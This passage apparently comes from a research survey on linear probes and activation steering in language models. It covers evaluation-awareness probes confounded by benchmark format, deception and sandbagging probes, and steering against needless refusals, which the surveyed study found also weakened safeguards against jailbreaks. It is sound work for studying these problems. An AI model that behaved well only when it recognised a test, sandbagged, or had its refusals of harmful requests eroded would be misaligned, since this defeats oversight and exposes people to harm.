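Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. Researchers have looked for it by fitting probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive format, often with four lettered options, that users rarely use.

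In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's purpose (evaluation or ordinary request) separately from its format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and Devbunova sampled them to match the benchmark questions in length. A language model then rewrote suitable requests in benchmark format, as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without saying they were a test. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

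The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from casual requests. The paired probe learned from all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
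| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe almost always classified a user's request as an evaluation when the request was in benchmark format. Results were much the same at the other layers. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than to formal language. Devbunova also found that some rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Removing these answers raised the error rate on multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to about 94%, so their presence had hidden part of the format effect.

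The evidence that the paired probe learned to recognise evaluations is weaker. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, and every casual evaluation prompt came from MuTual, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising MuTual dialogues. The opening line of such a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, so it's also unclear whether a genuine detector of evaluations should flag it. When Devbunova applied both probes to AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, neither classified any prompt as an evaluation. This may be because the requests look like ordinary misuse, but the result is no evidence that the paired probe had learned a general concept.

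Format also affects how models answer when asked directly whether a conversation is evaluation or deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on this question, then repeated the test on Devbunova's four groups. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.644 to 0.491. Among prompts in benchmark format, both models recognised over 90% of the evaluation prompts but almost none of the deployment prompts. Larger models may rely on format less. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons models wrote for their classifications below 5 billion parameters, but about 60% near 12 billion.

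### Thirty-six ways to frame one contrast

Another way to build an evaluation-awareness direction is to keep the task the same and change only the text around it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. For example, one evaluation introduction describes a trial under live supervision, and one ordinary-use introduction describes a private everyday chat. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use one gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël kept the task text identical and took the mean difference between activations under the two introductions.

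Two directions from the same pair of introductions, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. Adding more tasks therefore makes the direction a more precise estimate of the difference between two particular introductions, including any differences unrelated to evaluation.

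A low cosine doesn't prove that two directions rank examples differently, so Noël also scored the directions on 400 separate prompts labeled as testing or deployment. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Earlier studies compared this score between models of different sizes to find out whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated. The table shows the scores for four Qwen2.5 models with the same evaluation introduction and three different deployment introductions. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

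| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first introduction would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, but choosing the third would reverse that conclusion. Noël did not steer any model, so the result doesn't show that an intervention would have the opposite effect. Nor is this a reversed reading, because the score ignores the sign and treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7.

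Correlations over four models can easily be noise. Noël checked this by splitting the 400 prompts into halves and computing the trend for each of the 36 pairs on both. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples, so the choice of test prompts explains little of the variation. This check doesn't test whether other models would follow the same trend. But in two further series of models, the correlation with size was also positive for some of the 36 pairs and negative for others, ranging from −0.62 to +0.999 on six Qwen3 models and from −0.84 to +0.995 on four OLMo-2 models. Positive trends were more common in all three series, with 58% of pairs on Qwen2.5 and 83% on OLMo-2.

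Two published studies found trends in opposite directions, and both correlations lie within the range Noël obtained on Qwen2.5. Different introductions could therefore explain the disagreement, though the studies also tested different models.

Only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores came from consistent differences between the models. The models' ranking depended far more on the choice of introductions than on the choice of test prompts, so adding test prompts hardly makes the comparison more reliable. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs of introductions if models differ as much as the published scores imply. The differences measured among the four Qwen2.5 models were so small that no number of pairs would be enough without more test prompts.

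Natarajan and colleagues found a similar dependence for deception probes, and it also held on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. On that model, the choice of honest and dishonest instruction pair explained 71.0% of the variance in performance, compared with 5.8% for the layer and 4.5% for the training facts.

The test prompts are another weakness, because most of those labeled as testing are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built meaningless directions from one earlier study's data by randomly swapping the labels within each pair of examples. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. When two classes differ in so many superficial ways, even an arbitrary direction will separate them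 somewhat, and picking the best layer while ignoring the sign raises the score further.

This also affects the best evidence that models represent evaluation separately from format. Nayan and colleagues fitted probes on prompts from the same set of 400 and tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the rewording made a model's own classifications worse than chance. The probes therefore did not depend on the exact wording, but they could still have relied on topic, because rewording preserves a prompt's topic and questions about a model's situation differ in topic from requests for help with a message.

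### Nuisance features in reviews and biographies

The ally–rival game has one-letter answers, and the evaluation experiments depend on a few templates and introductions. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used real text and a wider range of concepts. One task was to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, with the reviewer's opinion of the food as the nuisance feature. Another was to distinguish surgeons from nurses in biographies, with gender as the nuisance feature. Two more were to detect negative sentiment in product reviews, with negation as the nuisance feature in one and references to the writer, such as "I" or "my", in the other.

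Klein resampled the training data so that the nuisance feature agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of examples. Klein then fitted many probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and compared their scores on test texts before and after edits that changed only the nuisance feature. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after such an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and 1 means they shift the score as much as changing the class would.

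With 90% agreement, probes that were statistically equivalent in AUROC had very different sensitivities. On Qwen, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the score meant to measure service by between 0.54 and 0.83 of the gap. Changing the gender in a biography shifted the occupation score by between 0.09 and 0.42. AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were less sensitive, as its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across tasks and models.

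The references to the writer are about equally common in the original positive and negative reviews, so they have no natural connection with sentiment. When Klein made them agree with negative sentiment in 90% of the training examples, the typical sensitivity was between 0.12 and 0.17. With 50% agreement, the good probes showed little net shift. The correlation in the probe's training data was therefore enough to create the dependence.

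Balancing the data worked less well for restaurant reviews. Even when food and service opinions agreed in 50% of reviews, the sensitivity of good probes on Qwen ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, and individual reviews often shifted by more than the average. The directions for the two opinions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one will partly respond to the other unless fitting corrects for the overlap.

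Klein also found a simple way to choose better probes, which is to pick the one that does best on labeled examples where the label and the nuisance feature disagree, rather than the one with the highest overall AUROC. For restaurant reviews on Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. Adding probes fitted after removing the nuisance direction from the activations to the candidates lowered the sensitivity to 0.34. The method needs labels for the nuisance feature, so it can protect only against shortcuts someone has thought of. The edits are also imperfect, since removing a negation by changing "not good" to "bad" may make a review more negative.

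Klein's tests measure which properties of a text change a probe's score. They don't show whether the model uses the probe's direction, and removing a confound from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. When Jayabahu steered models with both probes' directions, the mixed-fit direction generally changed the answers less than the ally-fitted one, even though it tracked the truth much better on rival trials.

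## Tests of whether the model uses the direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a probe's direction by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The experiments in this section mostly test a direction on the same kind of data that produced it, so a change of data can't explain the failures.

### What steering, ablation and swapping can show

Steering tests whether moving activations along a direction is enough to change the behaviour. It can succeed even with a direction that plays little part in ordinary text, because a large shift creates activations that no real input would produce. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component along the direction. If ablation has no effect, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

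A swap replaces the component along a direction with its value from another input. If w is a unit direction, h is the activation for a base input and s is the activation for a source input, the new activation is

h + (w·s − w·h)w.

Suppose the base prompt is about a person born in the 1920s and the source prompt is about one born in the 1980s. If the model gets the birth year from w, the swap should move its answer from the 1920s towards the 1980s. A swap therefore tests for a particular answer, while an ablation tests only for some change. The swapped-in component also occurs naturally, although its combination with the rest of the activation may not.

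Researchers can also swap the whole activation at one layer and position. This tests whether the activation there is enough to determine the output, but it doesn't show which direction matters. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a non-transformer language model, to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Copying the layer-22 activation from one input into a run on another closed 97.5% of the gap between the two outputs, but ablating the probe's direction at that layer had no clear effect.

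Any large enough change to the activations alters some answers, so steering needs to be compared with adding a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. They looked at wrong answers where at least one of five further samples had been correct. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, and a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so there is no sign that steering retrieved any facts. Among wrong answers that the model seldom repeated, however, steering raised the share of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, more than the 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction.

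An ablation should be compared with ablating a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions and, ideally, the same activation variance. When an intervention has no effect, another intervention that is known to work should be run through the same code to check that the code can produce an effect.

### Calendar dates

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports one of the clearest failures. It asked models how many days lie between two dates, such as March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98% of the variance in the day of the year. The probe predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position in the year, so its directions span a plane. Ablating these directions lowered the model's 42% accuracy by only 0.6 points, about as much as ablating random directions.

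They then used distributed alignment search to look for directions that do affect the model's output. This method adjusts a set of directions by gradient descent, according to how intervening on them changes the output. Ablating the four-dimensional subspace it found cut accuracy from 42% to 0%, while ablating random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. Three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, had accuracies between 44% and 51%, which fell to at most 6% when the subspace found by the search was ablated. On single-digit addition, the probe was perfect and ablating it did not reduce the model's accuracy, but ablating a subspace found by the search reduced it by 68 points.

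Fadnavis and colleagues trained the search to maximise damage, so it shows where the model is vulnerable, which may not be where it computes durations. After the intervention, the model no longer produced readable numbers. Disrupting a subspace needed for writing any number would have the same effect. The drop was 12.6 times the average drop on other kinds of prompts, which suggests some specificity to dates, but only if those prompts also called for numbers. A swap that moved the answer by the right number of days would be stronger evidence that the model uses the subspace to compute durations.

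If the researchers edited only the position just before the answer, as their description suggests, later layers could still have read the dates from earlier tokens, which could also explain the probe's null result.

### The angle between the two subspaces

Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the principal angles between the probe's subspace and the one found by search. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The angles averaged about 88°, almost a right angle.

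In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. With k = 4 and d = 2,304, this is 1/576, so a typical cosine is 1/24 and a typical angle is 87.6°. The measured angle was 87.9°, so the probe's subspace was no closer to the searched subspace than a random one would be.

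The angle alone doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's directions. The researchers also computed the gradient of the model's error for each prompt and took the four directions that captured most of the gradient's variation. These lay 85.3° from the searched subspace, only 2.3° closer than chance, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 6 points. Ablating six gradient directions, which lay at 85.8°, lowered it by 12 points. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle limits the effect of ablation, but the proof assumes that the output depends only on the searched subspace and that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others.

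### Wrong answers and invented countries

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the mean difference between correct and wrong answers in a simplified version of the activation space and added it at one layer, just before the model began to answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected 0% of the errors in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

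This is a demanding test, because adding a direction can't make a model supply a fact it doesn't know. The probes were also weak, with best AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. The rate of exactly zero is odd too, since even random directions corrected a few answers in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. A single intervention at one position may have been too weak to change many answers, in which case the result is little evidence about stronger or longer interventions.

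A model doesn't need to know a fact to decline to answer, so refusal is a fairer target for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering with this direction had the reverse of the intended effect, making the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The corpus stayed the same, so a change of data can't explain the reversal.

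They also built a direction from the model's output weights, the vectors that determine how strongly an activation favours each possible next token. They averaged the vectors for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". This direction separated invented from real entities about as well as the mean difference did, although the cosine between the two directions was only 0.11. Adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about invented entities, and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real ones. Two nearly perfect detectors of the same property can thus have opposite effects on behaviour, and testing them only as detectors would not show which one reduces fabrication.

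Galeone and colleagues suspect that the mean difference reflects differences in how the prompts were built, because the tokens it favours have no common theme. The success of the other direction is less surprising, since it directly raises the probability of words that often begin a refusal.

### Output format, truth and giving in to objections

Another intervention in the same study worked. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma 2-2B always wrapped it in the markers that display text as code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the opening code marker from those for "{", the first character of the JSON itself. The resulting direction separated wrapped from unwrapped output. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on every query, while the JSON stayed valid and its answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

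Galeone and colleagues built a direction to control which token comes next, and it also worked as a detector. The difference between the mean activations of wrapped and unwrapped examples was almost perpendicular to it. They had hoped that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one would predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. But when they built the detector from activations, its cosine with the controlling direction was close to chance for both format and invented entities, even though they could easily steer the format.

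Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions incorrectly and ablated a truth direction found with a method from *Truth is Universal*. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and ablating it flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers. As a control, they removed 16 randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder, which flipped 0.7%. This control is weak because most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing them changes almost nothing. A stricter control would have been a random direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the truth direction.

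Ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction flipped 6.8% of answers. Ablating 16 features that ranked high both for alignment and for influence on the model's output flipped 12.1%, even though it changed the activation less than half as much. In a separate test, ablating features that ranked high only for alignment shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as ablating features that ranked high on both measures, but flipped far fewer answers.

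When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 shared features on 800 statements, some of the model's answers flipped, but the model didn't become honest. Its answer changed from True to False on 86 statements and from False to True on only 4, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had apparently been using these features as evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushed it towards "False" whether or not that was correct.

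Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Their direction was the mean difference between cases where a model switched to a wrong answer and cases where it kept the correct one, computed within each question to cancel out the question's difficulty. Before collecting data, they decided to call a direction usable only if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models.

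| Model | AUROC | Correct answers reversed before ablation | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Ablating the direction clearly had an effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction separated the cases best. The reduction there was about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's validation performance predicts whether ablating it will matter, but with only three models, this is no more than a reasonable hypothesis. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so ablation may have had as large an effect there as in Qwen2.5-7B. They used the smaller model's weak direction as their negative control, which doesn't show what ablating a random direction would do in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B,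 13% of the outputs got stuck in repetition with or without the ablation, so that model wasn't behaving normally.

The Qwen2.5-1.5B direction also separated the cases better than directions fitted on shuffled labels. Statistical significance therefore wasn't enough to predict a clear effect.

### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so a direction can look better for steering only because it disrupts the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each direction changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from unrelated text. They averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the probabilities with and without steering. They then compared the steering effects of different directions at the same average divergence.

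Their directions moved from the covariance-corrected discriminant to the mean difference as the constant λ increased. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe differed from the best steering direction. Probes worked best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate, where their AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions closer to the mean difference. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and steering worked best at a larger λ than probing in 59 of the 60 combinations.

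How well the best probe steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment the two were about equal. Some directions between them had effects on sentiment 27% to 56% larger than the mean difference's, but the texts used to fit the sentiment directions differed from the prompts used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts, the advantage of these in-between directions vanished in two models and shrank in the third. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six combinations.

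The results agree with the distinction between filters and patterns, and with Marks and Tegmark's finding that logistic regression gave weaker steering in one of their models. Comparing directions at the same level of side effects is fairer, but two directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may still disrupt the task to different degrees.

### Probes fitted without a penalty

The way a probe is fitted can make its direction almost useless for interventions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. (This λ plays a similar role to the one in Sadeghi and Becker's directions.)

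The difference is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. If a component has variance σ² and covariance c with the target, its weight in a probe fitted on n examples is

c / (σ² + λ/n),

with λ = 0 for least squares. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has variance 1 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target, so least squares gives it a weight of 0.5. Another is unrelated to the target and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its covariance in the sample won't be exactly zero, and chance alone will typically make it about 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001 in size. Dividing by the variance, which is also 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1, twice that of the useful component. With λ/n = 0.01, the useless component's weight falls to about 0.01, while the useful one's barely changes.

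Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They fitted both kinds of probe, then swapped the component along each direction between people born in different decades. They also used distributed alignment search to find the direction that best moved the model's answer to the source person's decade. This goal is stricter than the calendar study's, because the answer has to change to a specific alternative.

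| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after a swap | Angle to searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Searched | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

(The reading error is the mean squared error on the fitting data, with birth years scaled to a variance of 1. The swap error is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer and the source person's decade.)

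The least-squares probe read the birth year best, but swaps along its direction had no useful effect. The error was 13.7, the same as without a swap. Swaps along the ridge regression direction roughly halved that error. The ridge probe's weights were fitted only to read the birth year, but the researchers used swap results to choose the size of the penalty. When the penalty was too large, the swaps became less effective again.

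Testing a probe on held-out examples doesn't always expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new examples. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, a least-squares probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than a ridge probe, yet had almost no effect when used for steering. The problem appeared even when they fitted the probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the only cause. The activations hardly varied along one direction, but that direction had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

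These results cover regression probes, not classifiers, and only one of the two models is a language model. Tiwari and colleagues saw a related instability in a logistic-regression truth probe. The 30 autoencoder features with the largest weights changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest one, even though the probe's accuracy on its training data stayed at 98% or higher under every penalty they tried. They didn't test how this affected interventions.

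A penalty doesn't guarantee a useful direction either. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted their calendar probe with ridge regression, and its directions were still as far from the searched subspace as random ones. The birth-year result is a counterexample to their view that this near-perpendicularity is a general failure of probes, because a ridge probe came within 26.3° of the searched direction. One possible reason for the difference is that the model has to report the quantity the probe reads when it answers the birth-year question, but has to compute a duration from two dates.

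### Information that survives an ablation

Jiang raises a more basic objection, that ablation tests can fail to show whether a model needs the information being ablated. Suppose an activation contains the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model also uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second instead, its performance doesn't change, even though it may depend on y completely.

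Jiang refitted probes after the ablation to check whether the information survived. The models were small networks trained to track whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, to combine rearrangements of three objects, or to count how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, ablating one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though the refitted probe still had perfect accuracy.

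To remove more of the information, Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another probe on what remained, and continued until probes performed at chance or the procedure reached a limit. On the odd–even and rearrangement tasks, ablating one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Erasing the whole sequence of directions eliminated 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. Larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the odd–even task lost 71% and 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces.

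In many runs on the small networks, erasure reached the limit of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions, before probes fell to chance. A subspace that large probably contains other information that the model needs. On the bracket task, removing even random subspaces of that size eliminated between 31% and 64% of the accuracy above chance. For that task, Jiang instead compared the effects of removing 32 directions, and removing the probe's directions still did far more damage than removing random ones in the transformer and the Mamba models. In one small Mamba network, removing 23 directions brought probes almost to chance without any loss of performance. The network may have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

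The objection applies most directly to null results, including the one for calendar dates. Fadnavis and colleagues also erased directions iteratively, which didn't change the model's answers, but they removed only four. The objection matters less for the truth direction, because ablating that direction did change the model's behaviour. This is evidence that the model responds to the direction, though it doesn't show that the model would fail without the information.

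Steering may not help even when erasing information hurts performance. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a bug is an unlikely explanation.

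When Liu instead erased the linear information about these failures, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The failure direction overlapped heavily with one that separates correct from incorrect answers in general, and steering every question along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu concludes that the model represents the failures in much the same directions it needs for answering the questions, so a fixed push can't correct the failures without disrupting the model's ability to answer. Steering may also have failed because the probe was weak. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (correlation of −0.002).

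## Interventions moved to new data: weaker, absent and reversed effects

A researcher can test whether an intervention still works on new data by fitting a direction on corpus A, applying it to examples from A and from corpus B, and reporting the signed average effect on each. The effect on A matters because steering can have the opposite of its intended effect even when the data stay the same. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found this for 15 pairs of model and concept. Few published studies report both averages. Most change only the prompt or scenario, or split a single dataset into parts.

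The findings also differ in what reverses. In some, only the probe's reading reverses, as when the roleplaying probe ranked sandbagging answers backwards. In others, an intervention's effect reverses on single examples or on average across a corpus. A reversed corpus average is the rarest of these results and the most serious for anyone who plans to steer every input. It could come from a change in the model's sensitivity, in the mix of examples, or in the probe reading used to choose which way to steer.

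A negative transfer score doesn't always mean that the effect reversed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports a score of −0.91 for interventions chosen on prompts with the evidence in random order and tested on prompts with a different order, but cautions that such a score means a severe mismatch, not necessarily a change of sign. For example, if the score were 1 minus the relative error, an intervention meant to have an effect of 1 that instead had an effect of 2.5 would score −0.5, even though its effect was in the intended direction.

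### Steering against needless refusals

Some of the best evidence from two separate corpora is encouraging. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used borderline requests from the PHTest dataset to fit directions that reduce such refusals. They then steered four models on new PHTest requests and on the hard part of ORBench, a separate collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

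They compared five methods, three of which are in the table: adding a probe's weights, adding a mean difference, and adding a supervised vector, which they optimised directly to make the desired responses more likely. Each cell gives the result on PHTest, then on ORBench. The first column of results is the share of requests the unsteered model answers, and the others are changes in that share.

| Model | Unsteered | Probe weights | Mean difference | Supervised vector |
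|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.84 / 0.43 | +0.10 / +0.32 | +0.08 / +0.15 | +0.04 / −0.21 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.84 / 0.52 | +0.10 / +0.38 | +0.10 / +0.34 | +0.04 / −0.02 |
| Llama-3B | 0.68 / 0.64 | +0.29 / +0.25 | +0.32 / +0.31 | +0.16 / +0.02 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.63 / 0.35 | +0.11 / +0.15 | +0.18 / +0.19 | +0.14 / +0.16 |

Steering reduced refusals on ORBench in 18 of the 20 combinations of five methods and four models. Steering with the probe weights reduced refusals on both PHTest and ORBench in every model. The effect was often larger on ORBench, partly because two of the models already answered 84% of the PHTest requests without steering and had little room to improve.

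Both exceptions involve the supervised vector. On Llama-8B, it raised the share of PHTest requests the model answered by four points but lowered the share of ORBench requests by 21 points. With 500 requests in each test, the gain could be sampling noise, but the fall is far too large to be. Among the few studies of this kind, this is the clearest case of an intervention's average effect reversing over a whole dataset. The vector was optimised on the model's outputs rather than taken from a probe.

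Goyal and Daumé don't explain the reversal. To keep the model safe, the training data also included harmful requests paired with refusals, and the vector may have made the model refuse ORBench's more alarming requests too. But they report similar trends without the harmful requests, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Goyal and Daumé also tested steering on harmful requests preceded by jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model drop its safeguards. Every method lowered the models' safety scores on these prompts, in all 20 cases, by 5 to 30 points. On the same kind of harmful request without a jailbreak, the score never fell by more than 10 points. Steering had the same effect as before, making the models more compliant, but now with requests they should refuse. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones. This overlap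 could explain the loss of safety, but no experiment tested whether it does.

### A vector that pushes every answer to one label

An intervention can also improve a model's answers on one kind of example and worsen them on another, even when it makes the same change to both. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a logic benchmark where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was almost perfect on rules such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice" and always wrong on contradictions such as "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

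One steering vector came from the difference in mean activations between examples the model got right and examples it got wrong. Applying it raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%. It also cut accuracy on 500 entailment examples from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model labeled 298 of them as contradictions.

The vector pushed answers towards "contradiction" in both groups, so accuracy rose on the contradictions and fell on the other group. With these figures, steering every example raises overall accuracy only if contradictions make up more than about 37% of the corpus.

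Yuan and Vlachos tested this cause directly. Adding the vector only at the token where the model gives its label fixed every contradiction, while adding it only during the written reasoning fixed none. Simply raising the score of the "contradiction" label gave the same results as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Vectors built from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, led to a similar collapse, to 35.4%.

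The study has weaknesses as a test of transfer. Nearly all the examples the model got right were entailments, so entailments weren't a new kind of data for the vector. The direction of the steering effect is also puzzling, because subtracting the mean for contradictions from the mean for entailments should, if anything, favour "entailment". Finally, according to the text, no steering strength repairs contradictions without harming entailments, but the accompanying figures show perfect accuracy at three lower strengths.

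### When steering strengthens what the model already prefers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more general reason for reversals in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that directions fitted to separate correct from wrong answers largely track the probability the model assigns to each answer. Adding such a direction should then favour whichever answer was already most probable, even if that answer is wrong.

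Suppose steering multiplies the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities by 1.2. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, the log-ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.49 and the probability rises to about 62%. If the model gives the correct answer only 40%, the same intervention lowers this to about 38%. This steering makes the model more confident but never changes which answer it prefers, so it looks helpful on a corpus where the model usually prefers the correct answer and harmful on one where the model is usually wrong.

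Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-3-4B, using questions about social bias and safety. They averaged the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers and used the result as a fixed steering vector. On both datasets, steering favoured whichever answer the model had initially preferred, whether it was correct or wrong.

Both groups of questions come from the same dataset, so the average effect reversed on a subset of that dataset rather than on a new corpus. Splitting the questions by the model's initial preference tests the proposed cause, but the groups may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

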